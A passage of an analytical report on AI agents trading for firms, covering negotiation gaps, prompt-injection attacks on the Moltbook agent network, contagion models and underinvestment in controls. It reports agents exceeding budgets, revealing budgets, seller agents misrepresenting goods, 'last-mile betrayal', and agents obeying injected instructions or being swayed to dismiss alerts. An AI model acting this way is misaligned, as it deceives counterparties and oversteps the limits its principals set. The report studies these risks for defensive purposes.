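Inspection in the simulation was far weaker. It returned a quality value stored with the listing, and this value fell within the seller's stated range in 16,357 of 16,396 inspections. Buyers therefore rarely had a reason to refuse. In the adversarial runs, inspections returned a value below the stated range in 38 deals, and buyers cancelled 31 of them. This small sample suggests that agents will usually refuse bad goods if they can see the problem, but the audit assumes that they would see it.

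The earnings figures also depend on an accounting rule for items whose recorded cost was more than ten times their sale price. Without this rule, neither the original increase nor the audited one is distinguishable from zero. The rise in bad deals is stronger evidence than the earnings figures.

### Losing to a better negotiator

Two experiments tested what happens when one side's agent bargains better than the other's. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimated wholesale cost. The researchers used deals between two agents running DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, as a baseline. They then gave one side a weaker model.

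Buyers with weaker agents paid about 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and sellers with weaker agents received about 7% to 14% less. Property raised the average price to about $1.4 million, so the most expensive items dominate these percentages. The models are also old. The experiment is better evidence that a gap in skill can cost money than of how much a firm would lose today.

Zhu and colleagues also found that some agents broke limits that existed only in their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. The best negotiator, o3, exceeded its budget more often than the less skilled GPT-4o-mini (2.7% of cases against 0.4%). A payment system that blocked over-budget purchases would have prevented the overspending, but it would not have helped a buyer that paid 2% too much while staying within budget.

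Some losses involve both poor bargaining and weak controls. Several buyers' agents told the seller their budget, although their instructions discouraged it, and then accepted a price above retail. A better negotiator might have withheld the budget, but a filter on outgoing messages might also have prevented the disclosure without making the agent better at bargaining.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) isolated the effect of capability more cleanly and used real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each had a Claude agent buy and sell for them in an office marketplace, with a budget of $100. In two of the market's four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Agents in every version could make deals without a person's approval, so they all had the same freedom to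 act.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The average price was $24.18 when Opus agents sold to Haiku agents and $18.63 when they sold to other Opus agents, but those averages may cover different goods.

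The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic also found that telling agents to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once it accounted for higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so a more competitive market might produce larger gaps or make people more alert to them.

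A firm that gets a poor price may need a better model rather than tighter controls. If B's agent talked A's agent up from $4,000 to $4,600, the order would still be below A's $5,000 threshold for approval. A could lower the threshold, but the employee approving the order would also need to know what a fair price was.

### Whether ordinary caution is enough

A strict firm can partly protect itself, whatever its counterparty does, by inspecting goods, delaying payment until they arrive and refusing anything that is wrong. In the *BazaarBench* audit, reliable refusal removed almost all the gain from cheating. For standard parts that A can count and measure on arrival, these precautions could prevent much of the direct loss.

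But in the audit, the share of agreed deals that ended in an accepted sale fell from 70.4% under ordinary instructions to 55.8% under adversarial ones. A buyer who refused the goods kept the money but had wasted time on the deal and still needed the item. For A, a week without bearings could cost more than the bearings.

Caution also helps only if the buyer can check the goods before it is too late. In the simulation, shipped goods had no inspection step, and all 14 bad adversarial sales that survived the audit were shipments. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which both sides used GPT-4o and buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying. Sellers misrepresented their goods when customer ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose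 if the claim proved false. The deposit makes lying unprofitable if the buyer reliably challenges false claims and the deposit exceeds what the seller saves by supplying the worse product. The buyer's caution then gives some protection, but only because the seller has put money at stake.

Checking the agent instead of the goods is also unreliable. Mittal argues that language models judge their own competence poorly, so even an honest seller's agent may misreport its skill. A buyer can set a test task with a known answer, but good tests are expensive. An agent with a good record may also cheat once the stakes are high enough to make it worthwhile, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal".

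The strict firm cannot get some of the information it needs. A can ask B to explain what it means by "deadline", but A cannot see whether B's agent has promised the same bearings to someone else, or whether someone at B has just withdrawn the agent's authority. A could ask again right before paying, but B's agent may repeat an outdated answer if it has not checked.

Even where caution works, the other side's weak controls make it more expensive. Suppose B's agent makes a bad promise in a fraction f of deals, and A's checks catch a fraction c of them. Each round of checks costs k, a bad promise that A misses costs L, and one that A catches still costs D in delay. A's expected cost per deal is:

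k + f × [(1 − c) × L + c × D]

In an invented example, k is $50, L is $4,000, D is $500 and c is 90%. If B's agent makes a bad promise in 2% of deals, A's expected cost is $67 a deal. At 20%, it is $220, although A's checks are the same. Perfect checks would reduce these costs to $60 and $150, but the laxer agent would still cost A more. The costs would be lower for a firm with cheap checks and little to lose from delay. A firm with a production line waiting might pay more for a supplier with better controls, if it could tell which supplier had them.

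## How losses spread or strike many firms at once

A buyer can limit losses in its own deals by inspecting goods and refusing bad ones. Inspection helps less if the same error reaches hundreds of firms, because the buyer's alternative suppliers may have failed too. Losses can reach that many firms in two ways, contagion and common failure.

In contagion, an error or compromise passes from one agent to another, for example in a message or an order. In a common failure, many agents fail from one shared cause, such as a faulty model update. Cutting every link between the firms beforehand would confine contagion to the first firm but would have no effect on a common failure.

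Unequal controls affect contagion and common failures differently. In contagion, a firm's risk depends on how strong other firms' controls are. A lax agent that obeys a harmful message and passes it on exposes more firms, while a strict agent that ignores it protects the firms further down the chain. In a common failure, the similarity of the controls can matter more than their strength. A thousand strict firms with the same faulty filter could all fail at once, while a lax firm without the filter would escape that fault.

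Nobody has yet documented a systemic loss and traced it to unequal controls between firms' agents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved only OpenAI's agents and harmed one outside company. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes research on the subject as just beginning, and identifies risks by constructing scenarios about a smart electricity grid and a welfare system. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from an experimental social network, small simulations and mathematical models.

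### How trouble passes between firms

In the earlier catalogue example, a hidden instruction led B's agent to give A's agent false bank details. The harm reaches a third firm only if A's agent acts on the message and then sends something harmful to that firm. At each further step, another agent must receive the harmful message, act on it and pass it on. A firm can therefore break the chain by limiting who can contact its agent, filtering what the agent reads or checking what it sends.

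An honest mistake can spread the same way. Suppose B's agent misreads a supplier's stock of 400 bearings as 4,000 and promises them to ten customers, whose agents then promise finished pumps to their own customers. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not stop this.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two US Federal Reserve researchers, distinguishes two routes for contagion. On the technical route, a compromise spreads through something the agents share, such as a password or a tool. On the other route, a compromised agent asks another agent to do something and gives a reason that makes the request look authorised. The persuaded agent is working normally and using its own legitimate permissions. Isolating networks and protecting passwords reduce contagion by the technical route, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that these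 measures were not designed to stop persuasion.

A firm that checks only the technical route or only persuasion can underestimate its risk. For example, if each compromised agent causes an average of 0.8 new cases by the technical route and 0.4 by persuasion, an outbreak using either route alone would die out. Together, the two routes cause 1.2 new cases per compromised agent, and in Nagaraj and Lee's model a large outbreak then reaches 31% of the agents. This assumes that an agent compromised only by persuasion can also spread the technical compromise. If it can spread only the persuasive message, the outbreak dies out.

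### When an outbreak keeps growing

Suppose a compromised agent sends a harmful message to 6 other agents. Strict agents act on 5% of such messages and lax agents on 40%. An agent that acts becomes compromised and sends the message to 6 more. All these numbers are invented. If a share x of the agents is lax, the average number of new cases per case is:

R = 6 × [0.05 × (1 − x) + 0.40 × x] = 0.3 + 2.1x

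If R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Once more than a third of the agents are lax, R exceeds 1 and the outbreak can grow until few agents are left to compromise.

| Share of agents that are lax | New cases per case (R) | Size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.4 agents on average |
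| 20% | 0.72 | 3.6 agents on average |
| 30% | 0.93 | 14 agents on average |
| 50% | 1.35 | About 30% of all agents, if it takes off |
| 100% | 2.40 | About 88% of all agents, if it takes off |

Below the threshold, one case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, counting itself. Above it, some outbreaks still die out early by luck. For those that take off, the final share of compromised agents, S, solves this equation:

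S = (1 − x) × (1 − e^(−0.3S)) + x × (1 − e^(−2.4S))

The bracketed terms containing e are the shares of strict and lax agents that end up compromised. When half the agents are lax, these shares are about 9% and 51%. The strict agents do far better, but 9% is still high for agents that would hardly have suffered an outbreak among themselves. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. In this example, a strict firm could reduce its 9% risk by tightening its own controls, but it could not bring R below 1 for everyone else.

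The threshold is lower if lax agents also have more contacts. This is plausible, because a firm that gives its agent broad permissions may also let it deal with more counterparties. Suppose lax agents send the message to 12 others and strict agents still send it to 6. It is easiest to count messages. A harmful message reaches a strict agent with probability 1 − x, and that agent acts 5% of the time and sends 6 more. It reaches a lax agent with probability x, and that agent acts 40% of the time and sends 12 more. Each message therefore leads to this many new ones on average:

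0.05 × 6 × (1 − x) + 0.40 × 12 × x = 0.3 + 4.5x

This exceeds 1 when about 16% of the agents are lax, assuming that lax agents send more messages but don't receive more. If they also receive twice as many, the threshold falls to about 8%.

Strict firms could respond by dealing only with each other. With 6 contacts each, R would then be 0.3 among strict agents and 2.4 among lax ones. The strict firms would be safer, but the market as a whole might not be. If 20% of agents are lax and everyone mixes, R is 0.72 and outbreaks die out, because most messages go to strict agents, which usually ignore them. If the lax agents trade only among themselves, an outbreak can compromise about 88% of them, or about 18% of all agents.

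In the model, agents choose contacts at random and decide independently whether to act, and nobody repairs an agent or warns others. Real firms deal with the same partners repeatedly, so many messages would go to agents already compromised, which would slow an outbreak. Warnings would slow it further. But an attacker could speed it up by improving the message along the way or starting in several places at once.

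An attacker who starts outbreaks in several places would also defeat some attempts to contain them by dividing the market. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak with an R of 2 reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that begins in one group to 20% of all agents, but an attacker who starts one in every group can still reach 80%.

### Attacks on Moltbook

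Researchers could watch attacks in an open environment on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents read and answered each other's posts in public forums. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the site launched on 27 January 2026, suffered a security breach four days later and had largely wound down by 6 February.

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments over 72 hours. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) identifies 506 prompt injection attacks aimed at AI readers, or about one for every 45 posts and comments. An agent that read a few hundred posts would probably encounter several. These are attempted attacks, which can spread only if an agent obeys them.

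Such counts are also rough. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which covers nine days of Moltbook, used pattern matching to flag attacks. That method can miss attacks in unfamiliar wording and flag posts that only discuss attacks.

The Decoder reports that researchers from the security company Zenity Labs posted links on Moltbook to a site they controlled, and more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints visited it within a week. The researchers deliberately stopped at a harmless request, but each visit meant that an agent had read a stranger's post and followed its link.

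This is better evidence than a count of attempts, but it doesn't give a rate. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered accounts, but nobody knows how many agents saw the posts. The test also measured only the first step. To estimate R, researchers would need to know how many of those agents passed the link on and how many others then followed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that a single injection could spread through a whole network of agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input. That is possible, but it depends on R, which nobody measured on Moltbook.

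Moltbook also provides little evidence of how often agents attack each other unprompted. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* quotes one of the researchers, Riegler, as saying that the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour". *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed the site's check for agents and ran spam and injection campaigns themselves. The source may matter little to a firm under attack, since its agent reads the same text either way. But it matters when using Moltbook to predict how business agents would behave, because most firms do not want to attack their trading partners.

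### Swaying a group of agents

Agents can also influence each other without hidden instructions. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested groups of 12 agents in which each agent had to escalate a security alert to a person or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five meetings, including its partner's choices. After 15 rounds, Magistrali and Shani replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always chose to dismiss, to represent agents that an attacker had taken over or that relied on corrupted data.

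The main alert was a borderline case, which an agent acting alone dismissed about a third of the time. In a group with no committed agents, the average chance of dismissal was already 53%. Among the remaining honest agents, it rose to 61% with three committed agents (a quarter of the group), 63% with four and 69% with six (half the group).

Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted this. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived late. A single agent dismissed them at rates about 4 percentage points apart, but in groups the gap was 28 points. A firm that tested its own agent carefully, and even obtained its counterparty's test results, could still be surprised by how the two agents behaved together.

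Records of ordinary interaction were more useful. Magistrali and Shani measured how honest agents responded to each other before any attack, then used those measurements to forecast the effect of two, four and five committed agents. The forecasts were off by 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.9 points for guessing 65% every time, so the records improved on a guess that was already close. A marketplace that holds many firms' records might be able to make such forecasts, but a single firm usually could not.

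A clear rule protected the agents far better than their own judgement did. In another test, the policy said that no one could dismiss an alert if a required record was missing. When six committed agents only chose to dismiss, the others' dismissal rate stayed at about 1%. When the six also gave a persuasive reason, it rose to about 5%. Agents with and without the rule resemble strict and lax agents, but Magistrali and Shani did not mix the two.

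Even after 30 rounds of pressure, average behaviour moved back towards its earlier level once the researchers removed or replaced the committed agents. Recovery was uneven, and some groups went back to mostly dismissing for a while. In a real market, a firm would have to find the compromised agents before anyone could remove them.

The experiment used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners, so it shows how a minority can steer agents that already have a reason to agree. A buyer and a seller have less reason to copy each other, but agents that share supplier ratings or fraud warnings might behave more like those in the experiment.

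### Giving more agents safety instructions

In the outbreak model, replacing a lax agent with a strict one always helps. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tested a similar assumption by giving a safety prompt to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the agents in a group of ten. The prompt told them to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations and to protect vulnerable people. All ten agents played characters in a residential facility where events became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. Fukui ran each version 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, 150 runs in total.

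Fukui scored each group on an index that rose with sexual content and private asides and fell with protective language. In English, the average score fell steadily from 1.27 when no agents had the safety prompt to −1.22 when all ten did. Giving the prompt to the first two agents brought the largest single improvement. In Japanese, the score rose from −0.52 to 1.00. The prompt therefore appeared to help in English but do harm in Japanese.

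The Japanese groups probably did not become more harmful. The index counted keywords and treated private asides as a sign of trouble. When the facility's authorities imposed silence, Japanese groups in which every agent had the prompt refused 74% of the time, compared with 52% for groups without it. A simple increase in harm would not easily explain the higher refusal rate. Fukui's explanation is that the Japanese agents mostly appealed to group harmony, which sounds protective but does not involve confronting anyone.

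The results for mixed groups are also less consistent than Fukui suggests. In Japanese, the agents with the prompt scored worse than the others in their group. Fukui writes that the opposite held consistently in English, but in the English groups where half the agents had the prompt, those agents also did worse, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.13 for the others.

The study was exploratory, and the researcher had not predicted the reversal. In a later study with three model families, the English improvement appeared in all of them, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. The setting also differs greatly from commerce. These results support only the narrow conclusion that firms should retest a control that works in one language, using groups of agents, before relying on it in another.

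### Why adding firms may not dilute a common failure

When losses strike firms independently, some firms lose more than expected in any year and others less, so the average loss per firm is fairly steady. A shared cause of losses makes that average less steady, and a short calculation shows by how much.

Suppose each of n firms has a yearly loss with variance σ², a measure of how much the loss varies from year to year. Suppose also that any two firms' losses have correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they move exactly together. The total loss has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². The average loss is the total divided by n, so its variance is that amount divided by n²:

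ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so the variance falls towards ρσ² rather than zero. Suppose each firm's loss has a standard deviation of $10,000. For 100 firms with uncorrelated losses, the standard deviation of the average is $1,000. If the correlation is 0.3, it is about $5,540, and adding more firms would never bring it below about $5,480.

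Correlation makes firms' losses happen at the same time, when their suppliers, customers and insurers are also in trouble. It does not change how much firms lose on average.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated this for agents that share a model. They calculated how much money per agent a firm would need to set aside to cover recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. The firm needed $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents on the same model. Pooling still reduced the amount per agent when the agents shared a model, but the firm needed about five times as much as it did for independent agents. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the dollar amounts do not describe any real firm.

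They also prove that when agents share a shock, adding more agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain minimum. In their example, ordinary losses average 0.15 per agent, and a 3% chance of a shock that adds a loss of 1 for every agent raises the expected loss to 0.18. The shock occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so with very many agents the average loss in those cases is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. If the shocks were independent, the average loss would approach 0.18 even in the worst cases as the number of agents grew.

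Stronger controls can still limit the damage if they do not depend on the part that fails. In the bearings example, firms A and B run the same model, so a faulty update that made it place far too large an order would affect both agents at once. A's payment system would still block any order above $15,000. B's limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the faulty model might ignore, so B could lose much more than A.

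Nagaraj and Lee go further, arguing that only prevention can deal with irreversible harm because monitoring detects it too late. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that a reviewer cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. They acknowledge that the result weakens if a reviewer sometimes can. A's employee, who approves large orders before the agent places them, is such a reviewer.

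### Acting together without sharing a model

Agents can also fail together because they respond to the same signal. A well-known case involving earlier software is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to a September 2010 joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

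High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts, then began rapidly trading them among themselves. This raised trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster even though there were few real buyers. Other firms' automated systems paused when they detected sharp price moves, which left even fewer buyers. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then regained most of the loss within about half an hour. A five-second automatic halt in futures trading helped stop the fall. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed.

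The Flash Crash has features of both categories. The firms used different programs, and none of them had been hacked or had sent another a false instruction. Each program responded to the same public prices and volumes, which makes the crash look like a common failure. But each program's trades also changed those prices and volumes, so the disruption grew as the programs reacted to one another. Similarly, if many purchasing agents read the same report of a bearing shortage and ordered early, their orders could create the shortage.

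Using different AI models would not necessarily prevent losses from arriving together. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents partly copy each other, so each adds a fraction λ of the others' average harm to its own. This raises the average harm from μ to μ/(1 − λ), so copying half of the others' harm doubles the average. A constant amount of copying makes losses larger but doesn't by itself make them arrive together. But if agents copy each other more in a crisis, their losses rise together even when every agent runs a different AI model.

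Whether AI agents do this is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models replayed a trading game designed to test herding. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. This is reassuring, but the models followed the crowd more when instructed to maximise profit, as they might be at a real trading firm. The experiment did not test whether they copy others more under stress.

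### Common standards without identical systems

Firms would want every agent to meet the same minimum level of protection to reduce contagion, but they would also want agents to differ to reduce common failure. A rule can mostly meet both aims by setting how well an agent must resist attacks and letting each firm choose which product to use.

In the outbreak example with 6 contacts, R stays below 1 for any mix of agents if every agent acts on fewer than one in six harmful messages. Strict agents already meet this limit. Lax agents would have to cut their rate from 40% to below about 17%, and they could use different models and filters to do so. An agent with 12 contacts would need a rate below one in twelve, so a sensible minimum standard would be tougher for agents that deal with more counterparties.

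Requiring all firms to use the same filter could also lower R, but it could make their losses more correlated. Suppose firms with varied filters each have a loss variance of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between firms. They all switch to one better filter, which halves each firm's variance to 50 but raises the correlation to 0.5. For a large number of firms, the variance of the average loss then rises from about 10 (0.1 × 100) to about 25 (0.5 × 50). The switch might still be worthwhile if it greatly reduced the average loss, but a firm that looked only at its own results would not see the increase in shared risk.

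Variety among systems can also help against contagion. Nagaraj and Lee note that a technical attack written for one system often fails on another. They expect variety to help less against persuasion, since a plausible reason for changing a payment may work on many models.

However, some models cheat far more often than others in Gray Swan's tests, so a firm that chose a weak model just for variety would probably make itself and its partners less safe. Variety also helps only if firms differ in the part that fails. Two filters from different vendors could share a weakness if both rely on the same model. And if every vendor designs its filter to pass the same public test, the filters may all miss whatever the test leaves out.

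Nagaraj and Lee conclude that policymakers should limit dependence on any single model before a failure occurs. This would be difficult when a few developers make the strongest models. Each firm has good reason to choose the best one available and bears little of the added risk when thousands of others do the same. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that, under their assumptions, firms linked by contagion invest too little in prevention.

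## Why firms protect less than they jointly should

When a firm tightens its agent's controls, it pays the whole cost, but other firms get part of the benefit. If those firms can't see the tighter controls, they have no reason to pay for them. Firms that each choose sensibly for themselves can then end up with less protection than they would have agreed on together.

The argument rests on three premises. First, protection costs the firm that adopts it. B would have to pay for filters and staff time, and an approval step would slow its sales. Second, other firms get part of the benefit, as when a filter at B stops false bank details from reaching A. Third, other firms cannot see the protection. If A could see it, A could pay more to deal with a well-controlled agent.

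Not every control a firm adopts benefits other firms. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models cyberattacks and AI, points out that an attacker who finds one firm well defended may turn to another. Each firm then gains by being a harder target than its neighbours, and together they spend too much on private defence. The paper also argues that firms spend too little on detecting attack patterns that are visible only across many organisations, but it supports this claim by analogy rather than deriving it. The shortfall in protection therefore applies to controls that stop harm from spreading between firms, not to those that only divert attackers to other firms.

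### Two firms that hold each other's secrets

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled this problem using airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta, and nobody at Frankfurt or Heathrow inspected the bag when it changed planes.

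The same model fits two firms that hold each other's confidential data. Suppose A's agent has a copy of B's supplier list, and B's agent has a copy of A's customer list. A firm loses L if its own list leaks. An unprotected agent leaks its own firm's list with probability p and the partner's list with probability q. Protection costs c and prevents both leaks. A second leak of the same list does no further harm.

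If B protects, A can pay c and be safe, or save the money and face an expected loss of pL. A therefore protects if c is below pL. If B does not protect, B's agent may leak A's list whatever A does. A's expected cost is then c + qL with protection and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. The factor (1 − p) appears because B's leak matters only if A's own agent has not already leaked the list. Protection is the cheaper choice when:

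c < p(1 − q)L

This threshold is lower than pL, so B's carelessness makes A less willing to pay to protect a secret that B may give away anyway.

With p = 0.3, q = 0.2 and L = $1,000, the threshold is $300 if the partner protects and $240 if it does not. The table shows each firm's expected cost at two prices of protection.

| | Protection costs $270 | Protection costs $350 |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect | $270 each | $350 each |
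| Only A protects | A $470, B $300 | A $550, B $300 |
| Neither protects | $440 each | $440 each |

If protection costs $270, A protects when B does, because its total cost is $270 with protection and $300 without. If B does not protect, A does not either, because its total cost would be $470 with protection and $440 without. The same is true for B, so both protecting and neither protecting are stable outcomes. The firms have a coordination problem, since each would protect if it could count on the other to do so.

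When protection costs $350, a firm does better by not protecting, whatever its partner does. So neither firm protects, and each pays $440 when it could have paid $350. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring a firm that its partner will protect doesn't help, because the firm still saves $50 by not protecting.

These results depend on the assumption that a second leak does no harm. Suppose instead that the losses come from bad orders, and that two bad orders cost twice as much as one. If neither firm protected, each would expect to lose pL + qL, or $500, and A's protection would save it $300 whatever B did. If protection cost $270, both firms would buy it, and the coordination problem would disappear. At $350 neither would, and each would be $150 worse off than if both had, compared with $90 before. Mutual assurance can therefore solve the problem only for losses that a firm can't suffer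 twice, and only when protection costs less than pL.

A firm has less reason to protect itself when more unprotected partners could leak the same secret. If A has shared its list with m unprotected partners, its threshold falls to p(1 − q)^m × L, which is $240 with one partner, $123 with four and $32 with ten. Kunreuther and Heal show that in a computer network the threshold approaches zero as the number of unprotected members grows. In their airline model, a bag can destroy only one plane, so with the same numbers the threshold would stay between $240 and $246 however many airlines there were. In both models, universal protection remains stable as long as protection costs each firm less than $300, but firms that start out unprotected may find it harder to get there.

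### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

Firms can also choose how much to protect, and how far they fall short of what they jointly should do then depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three cases in 1983, and Varian (2004) applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

| Case | Safety depends on | Example with agents | What firms do on their own |
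|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The least careful firm | Several firms' agents hold the same password | Match the least careful firm |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | A harmful message spreads through a market | Leave the work to the firm that gains most from it relative to its cost |
| Best shot | The most careful firm | One firm finds a flaw in a shared tool, and the vendor fixes it for everyone | Wait for another firm to look |

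The outbreak model is close to the total-effort case. R depended on the average share of harmful messages that agents acted on, so each firm's improvement lowered R a little.

Suppose ten firms would each lose $1,000 from a failure. The chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is their total effort and each unit costs $100. A firm acting for itself stops once the chance of failure falls to 10%, because further effort would cost more than it saves the firm. If one firm pays for that much effort, the other nine have no reason to add any. Acting together, the firms would continue until the chance was 1%, because each unit protects all ten. Counting both effort and expected losses, the group pays about $1,230 when the firms act separately and $560 when they act together. The best-shot case gives the same result.

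In the weakest-link case, x is the effort of the least careful firm. Ten identical firms could settle on any common level of effort up to the one that leaves a 10% chance of failure, since no firm gains by doing more than the others. That highest level is also the best for them jointly, because all ten would have to do more to reduce the chance further. So identical firms only need to coordinate on that level.

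Firms differ in how much effort costs them. Suppose a unit of effort costs one firm $300 and each of the other nine $100. The high-cost firm stops at a 30% chance of failure, and the others have no reason to go further. The jointly best level is 12%. Reaching it would cost the high-cost firm about $275 and save it only $180, but each of the others would gain about $88 after paying for its own extra effort. Together they could cover the high-cost firm's $95 shortfall and still be far better off. In a weakest-link setting, strict firms may therefore do better to help a lax partner than to tighten their own controls.

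Varian also found that choosing in turn can change how much firms protect. In the weakest-link case, a firm that visibly protects first can bring the others up to the best stable level. In the total-effort case, choosing in turn never improves safety and can reduce it, because the first firm may do nothing and leave the work to the next.

### Hidden quality

Firms could pay each other for protection if they could verify it. In an earlier example, A's expected cost per deal rose from $67 to $220 when B's agent made bad promises more often. If the controls that prevent this increase cost B $60 a deal, A could pay B an extra $100 a deal and both would gain. But if A cannot tell which suppliers have the controls, it will offer them all the same price, and B will save $60 a deal by going without them.

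George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars described how a market can deteriorate when buyers can't judge quality. Good controls are worth $153 a deal to A. If half the suppliers have them, A will pay at most about $77 extra to a supplier it knows nothing about. That covers the $60 a deal that controls cost a careful supplier. If the share of careful suppliers falls below about 39%, the extra payment no longer covers that cost, so they start to leave or drop their controls. Their share then falls further, and so does the price A will pay.

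Even an imperfect measure of a firm's precautions can help encourage them. *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (Cohen, He and Liu, 2026) describes an insurer that cannot observe how much its customers do to prevent losses. The insurer gets a noisy estimate before any loss occurs and gives a larger discount for a better result. The discount rewards prevention but makes the customer's bill uncertain. In the model, the burden of that uncertainty on a cautious firm rises with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise makes the same discount scheme four times as burdensome. Buyers who paid more for certified controls would impose a similar burden on suppliers if the certifier's tests were noisy.

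### Competitive pressure

Reid and colleagues argue that repeated interaction between agents favours whatever strategy extracts the most value, whether or not their firms approve. In one example, several agents share a daily allowance for an online service. Heavy use exhausts it early, so even the agents that used little have to stop. They conclude that a firm whose agents hold back is "quickly out-extracted", and that voluntary restraint therefore does not work.

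Their evidence includes GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models managed shared resources such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. This shows that agents may fail to hold back, but not that competition drives careful firms out of a market. Such restraint also differs from many risk controls, because a firm that observes a fishing limit loses income, while a control such as a spending limit may save its owner money.

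Competition can even push firms to protect more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms pay for their own accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. A firm that invests in safety lowers its costs and can take business from its rivals. Because each firm ignores what its rivals lose, the firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Maximising industry profit is not the same as doing what is best for customers, and the paper covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes.

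Whether competition encourages or discourages spending on controls depends on who pays for accidents. If A bears the loss from B's bad promises and cannot see B's controls, the $60 B spends on them only adds to B's costs, and a rival that doesn't spend it can charge less. The developer in Tsoy's model has a similar problem. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses its AI, but the fees it negotiates capture only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little.

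### The underinvestment theorem

In Theorem 5.22, Nagaraj and Lee extend the argument to a network of firms that all have the same basic risk, the same loss from a compromise and the same prevention costs. Each firm chooses a level of prevention from 0 to 1. Its basic risk falls in proportion to this level, and its cost rises with the square of the level. A compromise can travel along every path between firms, weakening by a factor t at each step, and t is small enough that the total over all paths stays finite.

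Under these assumptions, each firm's own best choice and the jointly best choice are:

own choice = k × (effect on itself)

joint choice = k × (effect on itself + effect on all other firms)

Here k is the expected loss from the basic risk, divided by a measure of how expensive prevention is. Neither choice can exceed 1. "Effect" means how much a compromise at the firm adds to risk. The firm's effect on itself includes risk that it passes to others and that later comes back to it.

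Suppose A and B can infect each other, t is 0.5 and k is 0.3. A compromise at A adds 1 to A's risk directly, 0.25 after travelling to B and back, 0.0625 after a second round trip, and so on, for a total of 1.33. It also adds a total of 0.67 to B's risk. Each firm considers only its own risk, so it chooses a prevention level of 0.3 × 1.33 = 0.4. The jointly best level, which includes the risk to both firms, is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

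The gap between how much a firm protects and how much it should for the firms' joint benefit is zero if it cannot pass problems on to other firms, and grows with the number of firms it can reach. A supplier to thousands of firms could therefore have a large gap even if its own risk were ordinary.

In a simulated network of 200 firms with illustrative inputs, requiring each firm to adopt its jointly best level of protection reduced expected harm by 39.1%. That figure overstates the net gain because prevention costs money. In the two-firm example, raising protection from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts expected harm by a third but cuts the total cost, including prevention, by less than 5%.

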